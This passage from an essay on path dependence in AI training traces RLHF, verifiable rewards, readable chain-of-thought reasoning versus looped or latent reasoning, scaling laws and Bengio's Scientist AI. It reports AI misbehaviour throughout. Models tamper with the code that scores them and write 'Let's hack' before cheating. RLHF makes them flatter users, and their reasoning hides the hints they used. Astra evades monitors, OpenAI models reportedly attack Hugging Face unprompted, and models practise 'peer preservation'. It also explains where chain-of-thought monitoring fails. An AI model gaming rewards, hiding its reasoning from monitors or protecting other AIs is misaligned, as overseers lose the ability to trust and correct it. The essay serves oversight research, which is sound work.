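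OpenAI's account attributes the flattery to rewarding users' immediate approval, and says the older reward had held it in check. This supports a narrower conclusion than the one often drawn from this case, that RLHF produces flatterers. A rater with clear instructions and no stake in the conversation is a better judge than a flattered user. But Wen and colleagues' results suggest that even careful raters won't be enough once the work is too hard for them to check.

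### Rewards from automatic checks

For some tasks, developers no longer need anyone's approval. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code passes its tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a simple way of learning from these rewards for its R1 model, which it released in January 2025. The model attempts the same problem many times, and the training program calculates for each attempt

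advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, so the program makes the correct ones more likely and the others less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the problem provides no training signal.

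An early version of DeepSeek-R1 learned from automatically checked rewards, without supervised fine-tuning or human preferences. Its score on a difficult mathematics contest rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. Flattery does not affect an automatic check, but a model can still cheat. In 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that leading models sometimes tampered with the code that scored them.

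Human preferences did not disappear from the training recipes. Lambert describes how the open ones have changed:

| Model | Main stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Examples to imitate; reward model; reinforcement learning on its scores |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | About 1 million examples; about 1 million preference pairs; automatic checks on about 10,000 prompts |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | Over 100,000 reasoning examples; automatic checks at large scale; about 800,000 more examples; automatic checks mixed with preference rewards |
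| GLM-5 (2026) | Examples; three stages of reinforcement learning; several specialist models combined into one |

The last step in GLM-5's recipe has become popular. Developers train separate specialist models in subjects such as coding, then train a final model to match each specialist's probabilities in that specialist's field. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, combines nine specialists. Reinforcement learning also uses more computing than it once did. For R1, it took about 5 percent as many chip-hours as pretraining, and Lambert expects the share to keep rising.

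The leading American laboratories publish much less, so it is harder to say what they do. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) states that all the leading laboratories use RLHF, but the company statements it cites date from 2022 and 2023. Lambert, who has built several open models, regards RLHF as one of many components in today's systems, used mainly to shape tone, format and other qualities that no program can check. That seems the most likely role for RLHF in the closed models too.

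Several parts of the original method remain in use. Developers still collect comparisons, though AI judges now make many of them, sometimes using a list of criteria written for each prompt. Reward models still score open-ended answers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls PPO the canonical algorithm for RLHF, while DeepSeek's simpler method and its variants have spread for problems whose answers can be checked automatically. The drift penalty is now optional. ByteDance's 2025 DAPO recipe omits it on the grounds that a model must move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning.

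### Which parts could have been different

In 2022, a workable alternative to RLHF was to train a model to imitate good answers, including its own best answers as chosen by people. OpenAI had used this method for text-davinci-002. Christiano thought it was nearly as good as RLHF, and in 2023 many companies believed it was enough. Direct preference optimization (DPO) was technically possible in 2022, but nobody had thought of it yet. Russell defended cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and Irving defended debate, but neither method was ready for a commercial chatbot.

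ChatGPT's success led other developers to adopt RLHF, much as GPT-3's success had spread its method of filtering web pages. This success was a poor test of RLHF, because ChatGPT also had a better base model, had a chat interface and was free to use. But the fairer evidence from InstructGPT also favored RLHF, so developers had a good reason to copy OpenAI besides fashion.

Researchers have compared PPO with DPO, and human feedback with AI feedback, on fairly equal terms and found mostly small differences. The comparison between imitation and RLHF is less complete because no one has published a large trial that uses the same amount of human effort for each. Debate and assistance games have received far less investment.

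Switching methods is much easier than changing the pretraining data or the architecture. A developer can keep the pretrained model and replace only the later stages, and the recipes have changed substantially about once a year since 2022, so lock-in is weak. The hardest things to replace are the preference comparisons and trained raters, which can cost an open project $100,000 to $1 million.

For tasks that no program can check, it seems nearly necessary to use people's judgments of a model's answers in some way, because recognising a good answer is easier than writing or defining one. The separate reward model and the particular algorithm were contested choices, and many developers have already dropped one or both. Treating quick approval as the measure of a good answer was also a choice, the one with the most serious consequences for alignment, and changing the algorithm does not fix it.

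## Reasoning in readable text

Before answering a hard question, current language models usually write out their reasoning, mostly in ordinary language that developers can read. This practice, called chain of thought, became standard only around 2024. Researchers have also built models that do some of their reasoning in internal numbers, which people can't read, and OpenAI reportedly used one such technique in a leading model in 2026. Because the convention is so new, developers can still decide whether to keep it.

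### From scratchpads to reasoning models

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can do before it has to write something. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained transformers to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before answering. For a long sum, the scratchpad held the digits and carries that someone would write down when adding by hand. The models became much better at long addition and at predicting what short programs would output.

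Jason Wei and colleagues got a similar effect without any further training in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They put eight worked examples before each question, and a Google model with 540 billion weights wrote out its own working. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 18 to 57 percent. Examples with rows of dots in place of the working did not produce this gain, so the extra computation from writing a longer answer could not alone explain it. Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on the same kind of problem from 10 to 41 percent.

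The next step was to train models to reason at length, using reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dates OpenAI's first convincing results to mid-2023 and describes the method as unlocking an ability pretrained models already had. OpenAI released o1, its first such model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this training teaches models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

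Researchers adopted each of these methods to raise scores, not to supervise the models. The reasoning was readable because the models had learned from human writing. Reinforcement learning on final answers does nothing in particular to keep it readable. The early version of R1 that learned only from automatic checks mixed languages in its reasoning and was often hard to follow. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced accuracy.

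### Feeding the numbers back

Between layers, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. To write a token, it has to reduce that list to a single choice from its vocabulary. The smallest GPT-2 model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a hidden state of 768 numbers. If each number takes 16 bits, then

one written token: log₂(50,257) ≈ 15.6 bits at most

one hidden state: 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits at most

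The hidden state can hold nearly 800 times as much information as a token. A model may use very little of that capacity, but the difference explains why people wanted to try having models reason without writing out words.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut, a system that does some of its reasoning without producing text. Coconut feeds the last layer's hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. It repeats this several times, then returns to ordinary text for the answer.

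Coconut had to learn from written reasoning first. Hao and colleagues started with worked solutions, replaced the first written step with hidden states, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remained. When they skipped this gradual training, Coconut did no better than a model that answered at once. With it, GPT-2 got these results:

| Task | Correct, answering at once | Correct, written reasoning | Correct, Coconut | Tokens, written reasoning | Tokens or hidden states, Coconut |
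|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 16.5% | 42.9% | 34.1% | 25 | 8 |
| Simple logic | 93.8% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 93 | 9 |
| Logic with more searching | 76.7% | 77.5% | 97.0% | 49 | 14 |

Written reasoning was clearly better at mathematics. Coconut was far better at the last task, where the model has to find a path through a web of facts with many dead ends. Hao and colleagues explain that one hidden state can encode several possible next steps, so the model can delay choosing between them, while a written chain commits to one step at a time. GPT-2 was five years old by then and tiny by current standards, so the table is weak evidence about large models.

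Coconut is also slow to train, for the same reason recurrent networks were: the model must compute each fed-back hidden state before it can compute the next.

Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, avoided some of this difficulty by adding the extra work inside each token. Their model has two layers that take in the text, a block of four layers that it can repeat, and two layers that choose the next token. With 32 repetitions, its depth is

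2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers

although it stores the weights of only eight. This design goes by the names *recurrent depth* and *looped transformer*. The model had 3.5 billion weights and trained on 800 billion tokens, with no special examples of reasoning. More loops improved its scores on reasoning tests, until it was doing about as much computing as an ordinary model with 50 billion weights. Easy tests stopped improving after a few loops, while mathematics went on benefiting for longer.

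Geiping and colleagues mainly compared more loops with fewer, so their results don't show whether looping is better than writing out reasoning. They call the model a proof of concept and looping a complement to existing methods. A looped model still produces tokens, so it can also write out its reasoning.

### Two reasons why the text might be informative

In July 2025, researchers from several rival laboratories argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that developers should try to keep models' reasoning readable. They propose having an automatic monitor read the chain of thought and flag signs that a model intends to misbehave. A person could then review the action, or the system could block it. They call this opportunity fragile and give two reasons for expecting monitoring to work.

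One reason models reason in text is that long calculations require it. In an ordinary transformer, information moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens. It can return from a high layer to a low one only through a token the model has written. Suppose a network has 100 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and a problem takes 1,000 steps in strict order. The model can't finish in one pass, so it has to write down intermediate results. This guarantees that the information goes through the tokens, but not that people can understand them. People usually can, because pretraining gave the model a strong habit of using words in their ordinary senses.

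The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they could do the task without it. In tests, some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in the program that scored them. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitor that read the reasoning caught 95 percent of such cheating in coding tasks, while one that saw only the actions caught 60 percent. This is useful, but when a model doesn't need to write its reasoning down, an innocent-looking chain of thought is poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

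The argument from necessity is stronger but covers fewer cases. Korbak and colleagues think it would cover the worst harms, since those would probably take long planning, but they concede that some dangerous actions take little reasoning. As models improve, fewer tasks also require them to write out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that OpenAI's Astra model, when it can't write out any reasoning, has a 50% success rate at a task length somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour of human work, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because the available test was too easy for Astra.

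### When the text leaves out what mattered

A chain of thought can be readable and still omit the reason for an answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards particular answers, for example by arranging the sample questions in the prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". Some nudges cut accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the nudge.

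Reasoning models do better, but their explanations are still incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

These experiments are stronger evidence against treating the text as a full explanation than against monitoring it. Taking a hint requires almost no reasoning, so the argument from necessity does not imply that such a small influence would appear in the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes measuring separately whether a reader can follow the text and whether the text covers the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

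OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested monitoring more directly, in 24 simulated settings. In almost all of them, a monitor that could read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor. In one test of sycophancy, however, the reasoning revealed very little, so it is a useful but incomplete record.

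### The rule against training on the reasoning

Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model for writing that it plans to cheat can remove the statement without stopping the cheating. Many safety researchers therefore want developers to base rewards on the final result and not on the reasoning. OpenAI describes the chain of thought as a private space in which a model can think anything without punishment.

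Even if a developer follows this rule, training the answers to look good can affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Korbak and colleagues also worry that a strict rule could prevent a better approach, since supervising the reasoning might make models reason more safely. They make no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users. Users could report problems, but companies would then be tempted to train models to make the text look respectable.

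Some developers already train reasoning text for readability, as DeepSeek did with its language reward. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, go further and reward reasoning that carries information about the model's own output. The method uses no monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. It improved monitoring for three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and for models they hadn't altered. *Monitorability Is Trainable* doesn't establish how long the gains would survive further training. If they last, the better rule may be to avoid training models to look innocent but allow training that makes their reasoning more informative.

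### Promises and a looped model

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well they can monitor their models, publish the results, and consider them when choosing an architecture. The co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but they wrote as individuals, so the article did not commit their employers to anything. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the European Union's code of practice has since turned the request to report into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

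The first public test came in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built Astra partly with recurrent depth. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) describes the reaction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Others were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors possibly copying the technique and taking it further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that reading chains of thought had been one of the few ways to reconstruct an incident that July, when OpenAI models, acting on their own, attacked the company Hugging Face.

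OpenAI researchers answered that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki wrote that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, infers that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, because GPT-4 could do little in a single step. That is a fair inference about how much Astra has to write down, but it is weaker evidence of how much it writes down when it doesn't have to.

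OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told Astra to evade monitoring. Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI calls preserving readable reasoning a core goal of its research. According to Gizmodo, the company also wrote that it would not accept further loss of monitoring beyond a limit, but it did not define the limit, so outsiders can't check whether it keeps that promise.

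Korbak, by then at OpenAI, attributed the decline to greater intelligence rather than to changes in architecture. Pachocki likewise expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), which Pachocki helped supervise, only partly supports this view. It confirms that lower perplexity goes with more unwritten reasoning, but finds that some changes in architecture also increase unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also give a model more control over what it writes. Readable reasoning would therefore probably become less informative even if nobody used loops, but that isn't a reason to add them.

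### What efficiency favours

Written reasoning is expensive because a model generates its tokens one after another, and each token adds to the text it must keep in memory. Kahn notes that many businesses were complaining about the cost of the best models when OpenAI turned to looping. Developers who pay for every token have a reason to prefer shorter reasoning.

Looping also uses compute and memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every loop adds another pass through the repeated layers, and that standard software stores a separate set of keys and values for each loop. With 32 loops, the repeated block needs 32 times as much memory for keys and values as it would with one. A model that uses a few loops and a shorter chain of thought therefore seems more efficient than one that writes nothing. Coconut's slow training is another obstacle to dropping text altogether.

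The pressure also affects the choice of model size. OpenAI trained a family of models that differed a hundredfold in pretraining computation, and found that a smaller model can nearly match a larger one if it reasons for longer. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation for each answer, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, so the size of the tax is uncertain. A company that chooses the smaller model while its competitors don't will have a slower or more expensive product.

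### Adopted without a dispute

Looped transformers are older than scratchpads. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), which proposes a newer version, traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2019. But when o1 appeared, no looped model could compete with written reasoning, so readable text, a by-product of text prediction, was not a contested choice. It has since become contested, with Hao, Geiping and their colleagues developing the alternative, and Korbak and colleagues arguing for caution.

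Reasoning in readable text became the convention because it scored higher and because training on existing text is easy. No one has tested the alternative, reasoning without readable text, on equal terms at a useful scale. Hao and colleagues' comparison was fair but tiny. A convincing comparison would train two large models that differ only in how they reason, then measure their abilities and how well people can monitor them.

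A transformer of fixed depth almost has to write something down during long calculations, but it doesn't have to use words that people understand, and it will do so only as long as training happens to preserve this. A developer who wants to add loops has to repeat pretraining, but can keep most of the data, chips and later training. The main drawback of switching would be weaker oversight, because monitors built to read text would have less to read. OpenAI concluded from Astra that it needs ways of auditing alignment beyond the chain of thought.

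## What path dependence implies for alignment

A default in AI can disappear within a couple of years. In 2020 a team mostly at OpenAI published a rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more text, and laboratories sized several very large models in line with it. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that the rule wasted computing power, and developers soon dropped it. Defaults that affect safety are often harder to change.

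### Two rules for the same budget

Training a transformer takes roughly

C = 6ND

operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. Each token costs about two operations per weight for the prediction and four for working out how to adjust the weights. With a fixed budget, doubling the size of the model halves the text it can learn from.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights to find the best division. (This is the Kaplan who later argued against a limit on perplexity.) They estimated that

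N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

so a developer with ten times as much computing should build a model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with more than 400 models of up to 16 billion weights. They found that size and text should grow in step:

N ∝ C^0.5 and D ∝ C^0.5

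Ten times as much compute is then enough to train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much text. The ratio is about 20 tokens per weight.

DeepMind had spent 5.76 × 10²³ operations on a model called Gopher. Kaplan and colleagues count computing in petaflop-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, so Gopher's budget was about 6,670. At the batch size they recommend, their formula uses half the budget:

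N = 1.3 billion × 3,335^0.73 ≈ 485 billion weights

which leaves enough computing for about 198 billion tokens. Under the later rule, D is 20N, so C = 120N² and

N = √(5.76 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 69 billion weights

with about 1.4 trillion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss. With the corrected constants that Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, use, it is

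loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

The 1.82 is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few weights and too little text:

| Division of the budget | Weights | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 485 billion | 198 billion | 0.04 | 0.15 | 2.01 |
| Gopher as built | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
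| 20 tokens per weight | 69 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

The totals look close, but the avoidable part of the loss falls by about a fifth between the top row and the bottom one.

To check the prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computing as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on the MMLU exam, against Gopher's 60.0, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. Professional forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023, more than a year later, to be 63.4. On BIG-bench, a varied set of language tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent and Gopher 54.4. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, so the new division may not explain all of the improvement. But Chinchilla was also much cheaper to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's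 size, which gave competitors a strong reason to take the result seriously.

### What went wrong in 2020

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which usually shrinks as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, designed for about 130 billion tokens, which made short training runs look less effective than they could have been.

That explanation turned out to be mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then corrected its settings one after another:

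| Setting corrected, keeping the earlier corrections | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Count the computing in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size | 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues' own exponent was 0.88 before they adjusted it for batch size. The warm-up, an opening period in which the learning rate rises, lasted so long in the 2020 experiments that some small models should have finished training before it ended. Tailoring the learning rate's decline to each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested, moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final match did not depend on this change.

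Pearce and Song attribute most of the error to how Kaplan and colleagues counted weights. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, which is a large part of a tiny model and a negligible part of a huge one. When Pearce and Song applied the 2020 counting method to Hoffmann's formula, using models of the 2020 sizes, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. The two explanations differ on how much each cause mattered, but both trace the error to experiments on models too small to represent the ones people wanted to build.

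The newer rule has held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the sizes of Hoffmann's models were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but that the best ratio stayed near 20 whichever sizes they used. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both laws and mostly predicts losses more accurately than Chinchilla's formula. Developers often ignore the ratio on purpose. Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 model, for example, on about 1,900 tokens per weight. Hoffmann's rule is meant to get the lowest loss from a training budget. Training a small model for so long wastes computing by that standard, but it makes sense for a company that expects to run the model billions of times.

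### Four kinds of switching cost

DeepMind could test the new rule on small models, confirm it with one large one, and keep its architecture, chips and nearly all its code. It didn't need anyone else to agree, and a laboratory that switched first kept the savings in computing for itself. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching rules reduced the computing needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 for Google's much larger PaLM.

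Few other defaults are so easy to change. It helps to separate four costs:

| Cost | What a developer loses by switching | In the change to Chinchilla's rule | Where it is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Chips, code and data that fit the old method | Little, apart from the need for more text | An architecture that does not rely on multiplying matrices |
| Skills | Years of practice with the old method | Almost nothing | Statisticians' alternatives to the 5 percent test |
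| Comparability | A clear comparison with earlier results | Almost nothing, since the tests stayed the same | Dropping Common Crawl, as BigScience found |
| Coordination | Ground to rivals who do not switch | Nothing, since the first to switch gained | Smaller models that reason at length in readable text |

Tools, skills and comparability mostly impose one-off burdens, which a rich laboratory can choose to bear. Coordination is different because the burden lasts as long as rivals hold out. Suppose four laboratories could each adopt a safer method. Each adoption sets the adopter back 3 units but benefits every laboratory by 1, because a disaster caused by any of them would hurt them all. A laboratory that switches alone loses 3 and gains 1. If all four switch, each loses 3 and gains 4, so all are better off, but none has a reason to go first.

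The main difference from the Chinchilla case is the incentive to correct the mistake. Competition corrected an expensive mistake about efficiency in two years, but a mistake of the same size about safety could last much longer, because whoever corrected it would pay for the work and share the benefit with everyone else.

### Has AI research narrowed?

Switching is also harder if nobody has kept working on the alternatives. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of this in 1.84 million scientific preprints posted up to August 2020. They picked out the AI papers, used a statistical model to sort the words in their abstracts into topics, and measured topic diversity in three ways.

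A small example shows how the measures differ. Suppose a field has three topics. Two are kinds of neural network, at a distance of 0.2 from each other. The third is logic, at a distance of 1 from both.

| Measure | Equal thirds | 45, 45 and 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Balance: 1 − Σp² | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Rao–Stirling: Σ p₁p₂d over all pairs | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Weitzman: length of the tree joining the topics | 1.2 | 1.2 |

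Here p is a topic's share of the papers and d is the distance between two topics. Balance falls when work becomes concentrated in a few topics. The Rao–Stirling measure falls further in this case, because the topics that grew are nearly the same. Weitzman's measure doesn't change as long as somebody still works on logic, so it reflects which ideas survive, however few people hold them.

On the first two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. Weitzman's measure rose earlier and more smoothly before levelling off. Klinger and colleagues mostly found that diversity stopped rising while the field grew enormously, with signs of decline in some versions of the analysis, so "narrowing" is a strong word for most of their results.

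They also compared random samples of 1,000 papers and found that research involving companies was less diverse on every measure. The evidence for individual organisations is weaker. They made 18 estimates of the difference between companies and other institutions, allowing for how much each one published. By my count, only five are clearly distinguishable from zero, though all five show companies as narrower. Some of the institutions with the least varied research were leading universities, including MIT and Stanford.

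The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay on these results, points out that concentration might be efficient because researchers stop wasting effort on dead ends. We can't determine whether that is so by counting topics. But Klinger and colleagues give a reason to doubt that market incentives produce the right balance. They cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology even when everyone would benefit from keeping an alternative going. The OECD essay suggests long-term public funding for work outside deep learning, and benchmarks that reward what the alternatives are good at. Klinger and colleagues' data end before ChatGPT, so they don't show how the later boom affected diversity.

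### Path dependence within one training run

Alignment researchers also use "path dependence" to mean how much a finished model depends on the order and details of its training. A field can be path dependent while its training runs are not, and vice versa.

Suppose an assistant would score equally well in training by telling the truth or by saying what the rater believes. If path dependence is high, the model keeps whichever habit it happens to learn first, because it already gets the training examples right and the loss puts little pressure on it to learn the other. If path dependence is low, later training replaces early habits with whatever solution the data and the architecture favour, and every run ends with much the same solution.

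There is evidence both for and against path dependence in training. If someone trains a very small network with a penalty on large weights for its first hundred steps and then removes the penalty, thousands of steps later the network can still draw the boundary between classes where the penalty put it. But transformers of many sizes develop *induction heads*, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, at around the same point in training. Path dependence probably varies with the training method and the property in question.

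What developers should do about early-stage defaults depends on it:

| | If path dependence is high | If it is low |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of early training data | May fix lasting habits | Matters less if later training covers the same ground |
| Safety checks halfway through | Predict the finished model | May be out of date by the end |
| Another laboratory's safety results | May fail after small changes to the recipe | More likely to hold for similar recipes |
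| Best place to intervene | Early | Late, or in the data and objective as a whole |

When path dependence is high, early choices strongly affect the result, but one laboratory's success is harder for another to copy. Low path dependence makes results more consistent, which helps alignment only if those results are safe.

The experiments on pretraining and midtraining documents give mixed evidence of path dependence. In one case the effects outlasted later training on other subjects, while in another a few contrary examples largely reversed them. Most of those models were trained only once. Repeating small runs with different random initializations and data orders would show how much safety properties vary, and would cost far less than guessing wrong when training a large model.

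### Did anyone choose today's safety properties?

Some of the properties that safety researchers rely on or worry about are side effects. Developers had models write out their reasoning because it raised scores, and the reasoning happened to be readable. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that predicting human-written text may also teach models human drives. This could explain "peer preservation", in which a model breaks safety rules to protect other AI systems without being asked. This is a hypothesis, but if it is right, the behaviour results from a decision about data that developers made for other reasons.

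A sceptic can reply that competition would have produced the same result by another route. A laboratory that refused web text or reinforcement learning would have fallen behind one that used them, and the winner's models would have had the same side effects. The dispute over whether RLHF was inevitable depended on a similar claim, and the quick abandonment of Kaplan's rule is good evidence for it.

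But competition selects for what customers notice and benchmarks measure. If Kaplan's rule had not affected performance but had made models slightly more deceptive, no rival would have earned anything by correcting it. So I think the sceptic is mostly right about broad methods that make models much more capable, such as training on a lot of text. Their argument is much weaker for choices that barely affect capability, like which stories about AI a model is trained on or whether a test rewards guessing. Those are also the choices developers can most easily change.

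### Changing a default early

How hard a default is to change depends more on how much people have built on it than on its age. The scaling rule that Chinchilla replaced had already guided some of the largest models in the world, but it was still easy to drop because not much depended on it. Readable reasoning became standard only around 2024, yet monitoring systems and incident investigations already depend on it.

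A different path need not be a safer one, and developers know least about the alternatives when changing course is easiest. Looped transformers existed in 2019. If the field had adopted them then for their elegance, models might now do much more of their reasoning without writing it out, and safety researchers would be regretting the choice. Showing that a default arose by accident does not show whether it was a lucky one. Most regrets about AI defaults would fall under Liebowitz and Margolis's second degree of path dependence, where nobody could have known better at the time.

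This objection defeats the argument for switching early on principle, but there is still a good argument for testing alternatives early and measuring honesty and ease of monitoring as well as accuracy. Researchers usually compare architectures on loss and benchmark scores alone, so when an alternative wins, nobody knows how it affects safety until companies have started to use it.

### Losing what safety researchers already know

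Findings about one design may not hold for another, especially if they depend on readable reasoning or attention weights. Someone could take this as a reason not to rely too heavily on current systems.

The best reason to keep current conventions is that researchers have spent years learning how transformers trained on web text go wrong. A developer who switches to an unfamiliar design loses some of that knowledge for a safety benefit that may be only theoretical. I find this objection persuasive for radical changes, because the new design would have to be considerably safer just to make up for the loss.

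The loss would be smaller for tests of behaviour and limits on what an agent can access, which should mostly survive a change of architecture. Developers may switch anyway to save money, as some are already doing with hybrid and looped models. Safety researchers don't control that decision, so they would do better to try their tools on small public versions of the likely successors before those designs spread.

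### Scientist AI

The best-known proposal for a different path comes from Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who founded the nonprofit LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that leading companies are building agents that plan and act for themselves, and that current training methods can give such agents goals nobody specified. It proposes that developers build a non-agentic "Scientist AI" instead.

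LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* traces the problem to companies' default of training assistants to please people, which amounts to training them to care about the effects of their answers. This leads to flattery and could also lead to hidden goals. Training AI to imitate people is also dangerous, since people deceive one another and try to stay alive. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

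The core of the design is a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true, given other statements. It differs from an ordinary language model in two main ways. First, its training data distinguish facts from what people say. An ordinary model might be trained on "this investment cannot fail", while the Predictor would be trained on "a salesman wrote that this investment cannot fail", which makes the claim evidence about the salesman as well as the investment. Second, its training ignores the consequences of its predictions. A forecast that a bank will collapse can cause the collapse by frightening customers into withdrawing their money. A system rewarded when such forecasts come true might learn to make self-fulfilling predictions, and the Predictor's training is meant to remove that incentive.

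The Predictor could then act as a guardrail. When an ordinary agent proposes an action, such as installing a software patch, the Predictor estimates the probability that it will cause harm, and another program blocks it if the probability is too high. The guardrail would have to be very accurate. Suppose that agents propose a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A guardrail that catches 99 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks one in a thousand harmless ones would let through one harmful action every ten days. It would also block about 1,000 harmless actions a day, and customers would be tempted to turn it off.

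*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio and colleagues at LawZero and several universities, argues formally that such a Predictor can forecast what agents will do without becoming an agent itself. It also argues that the constraints that make the Predictor accurate penalize coordinated deception. The guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent, and the argument does not cover such agents, although LawZero is working on them. LawZero notes in its summary that the argument also rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes.

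On 16 September Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for the project, according to LawZero (2026), but the published case for Scientist AI is still mostly theoretical. The main open question is whether large-scale training can get close enough to the ideal Predictor, especially for rare and unfamiliar dangers, where there is little data to learn from and a guardrail matters most.

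How hard adoption would be depends on the version. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, and that it hopes to work with firms such as Cohere. That is a modest change, because a company could test the guardrail on its own, keep everything it has built, and perhaps win customers who worry about rogue agents. *AI Safety* likewise treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system, alongside independent checks and operational controls.

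Replacing agents altogether would be far harder. Customers want work done, so a developer that sold only predictions would lose business to competitors that sold agents. Replacement would therefore need regulation or an agreement among rivals. It also wouldn't settle what to do about people who turn a good predictor into an agent, which may be easy. The guardrail seems worth developing even if the plan to replace agents fails.

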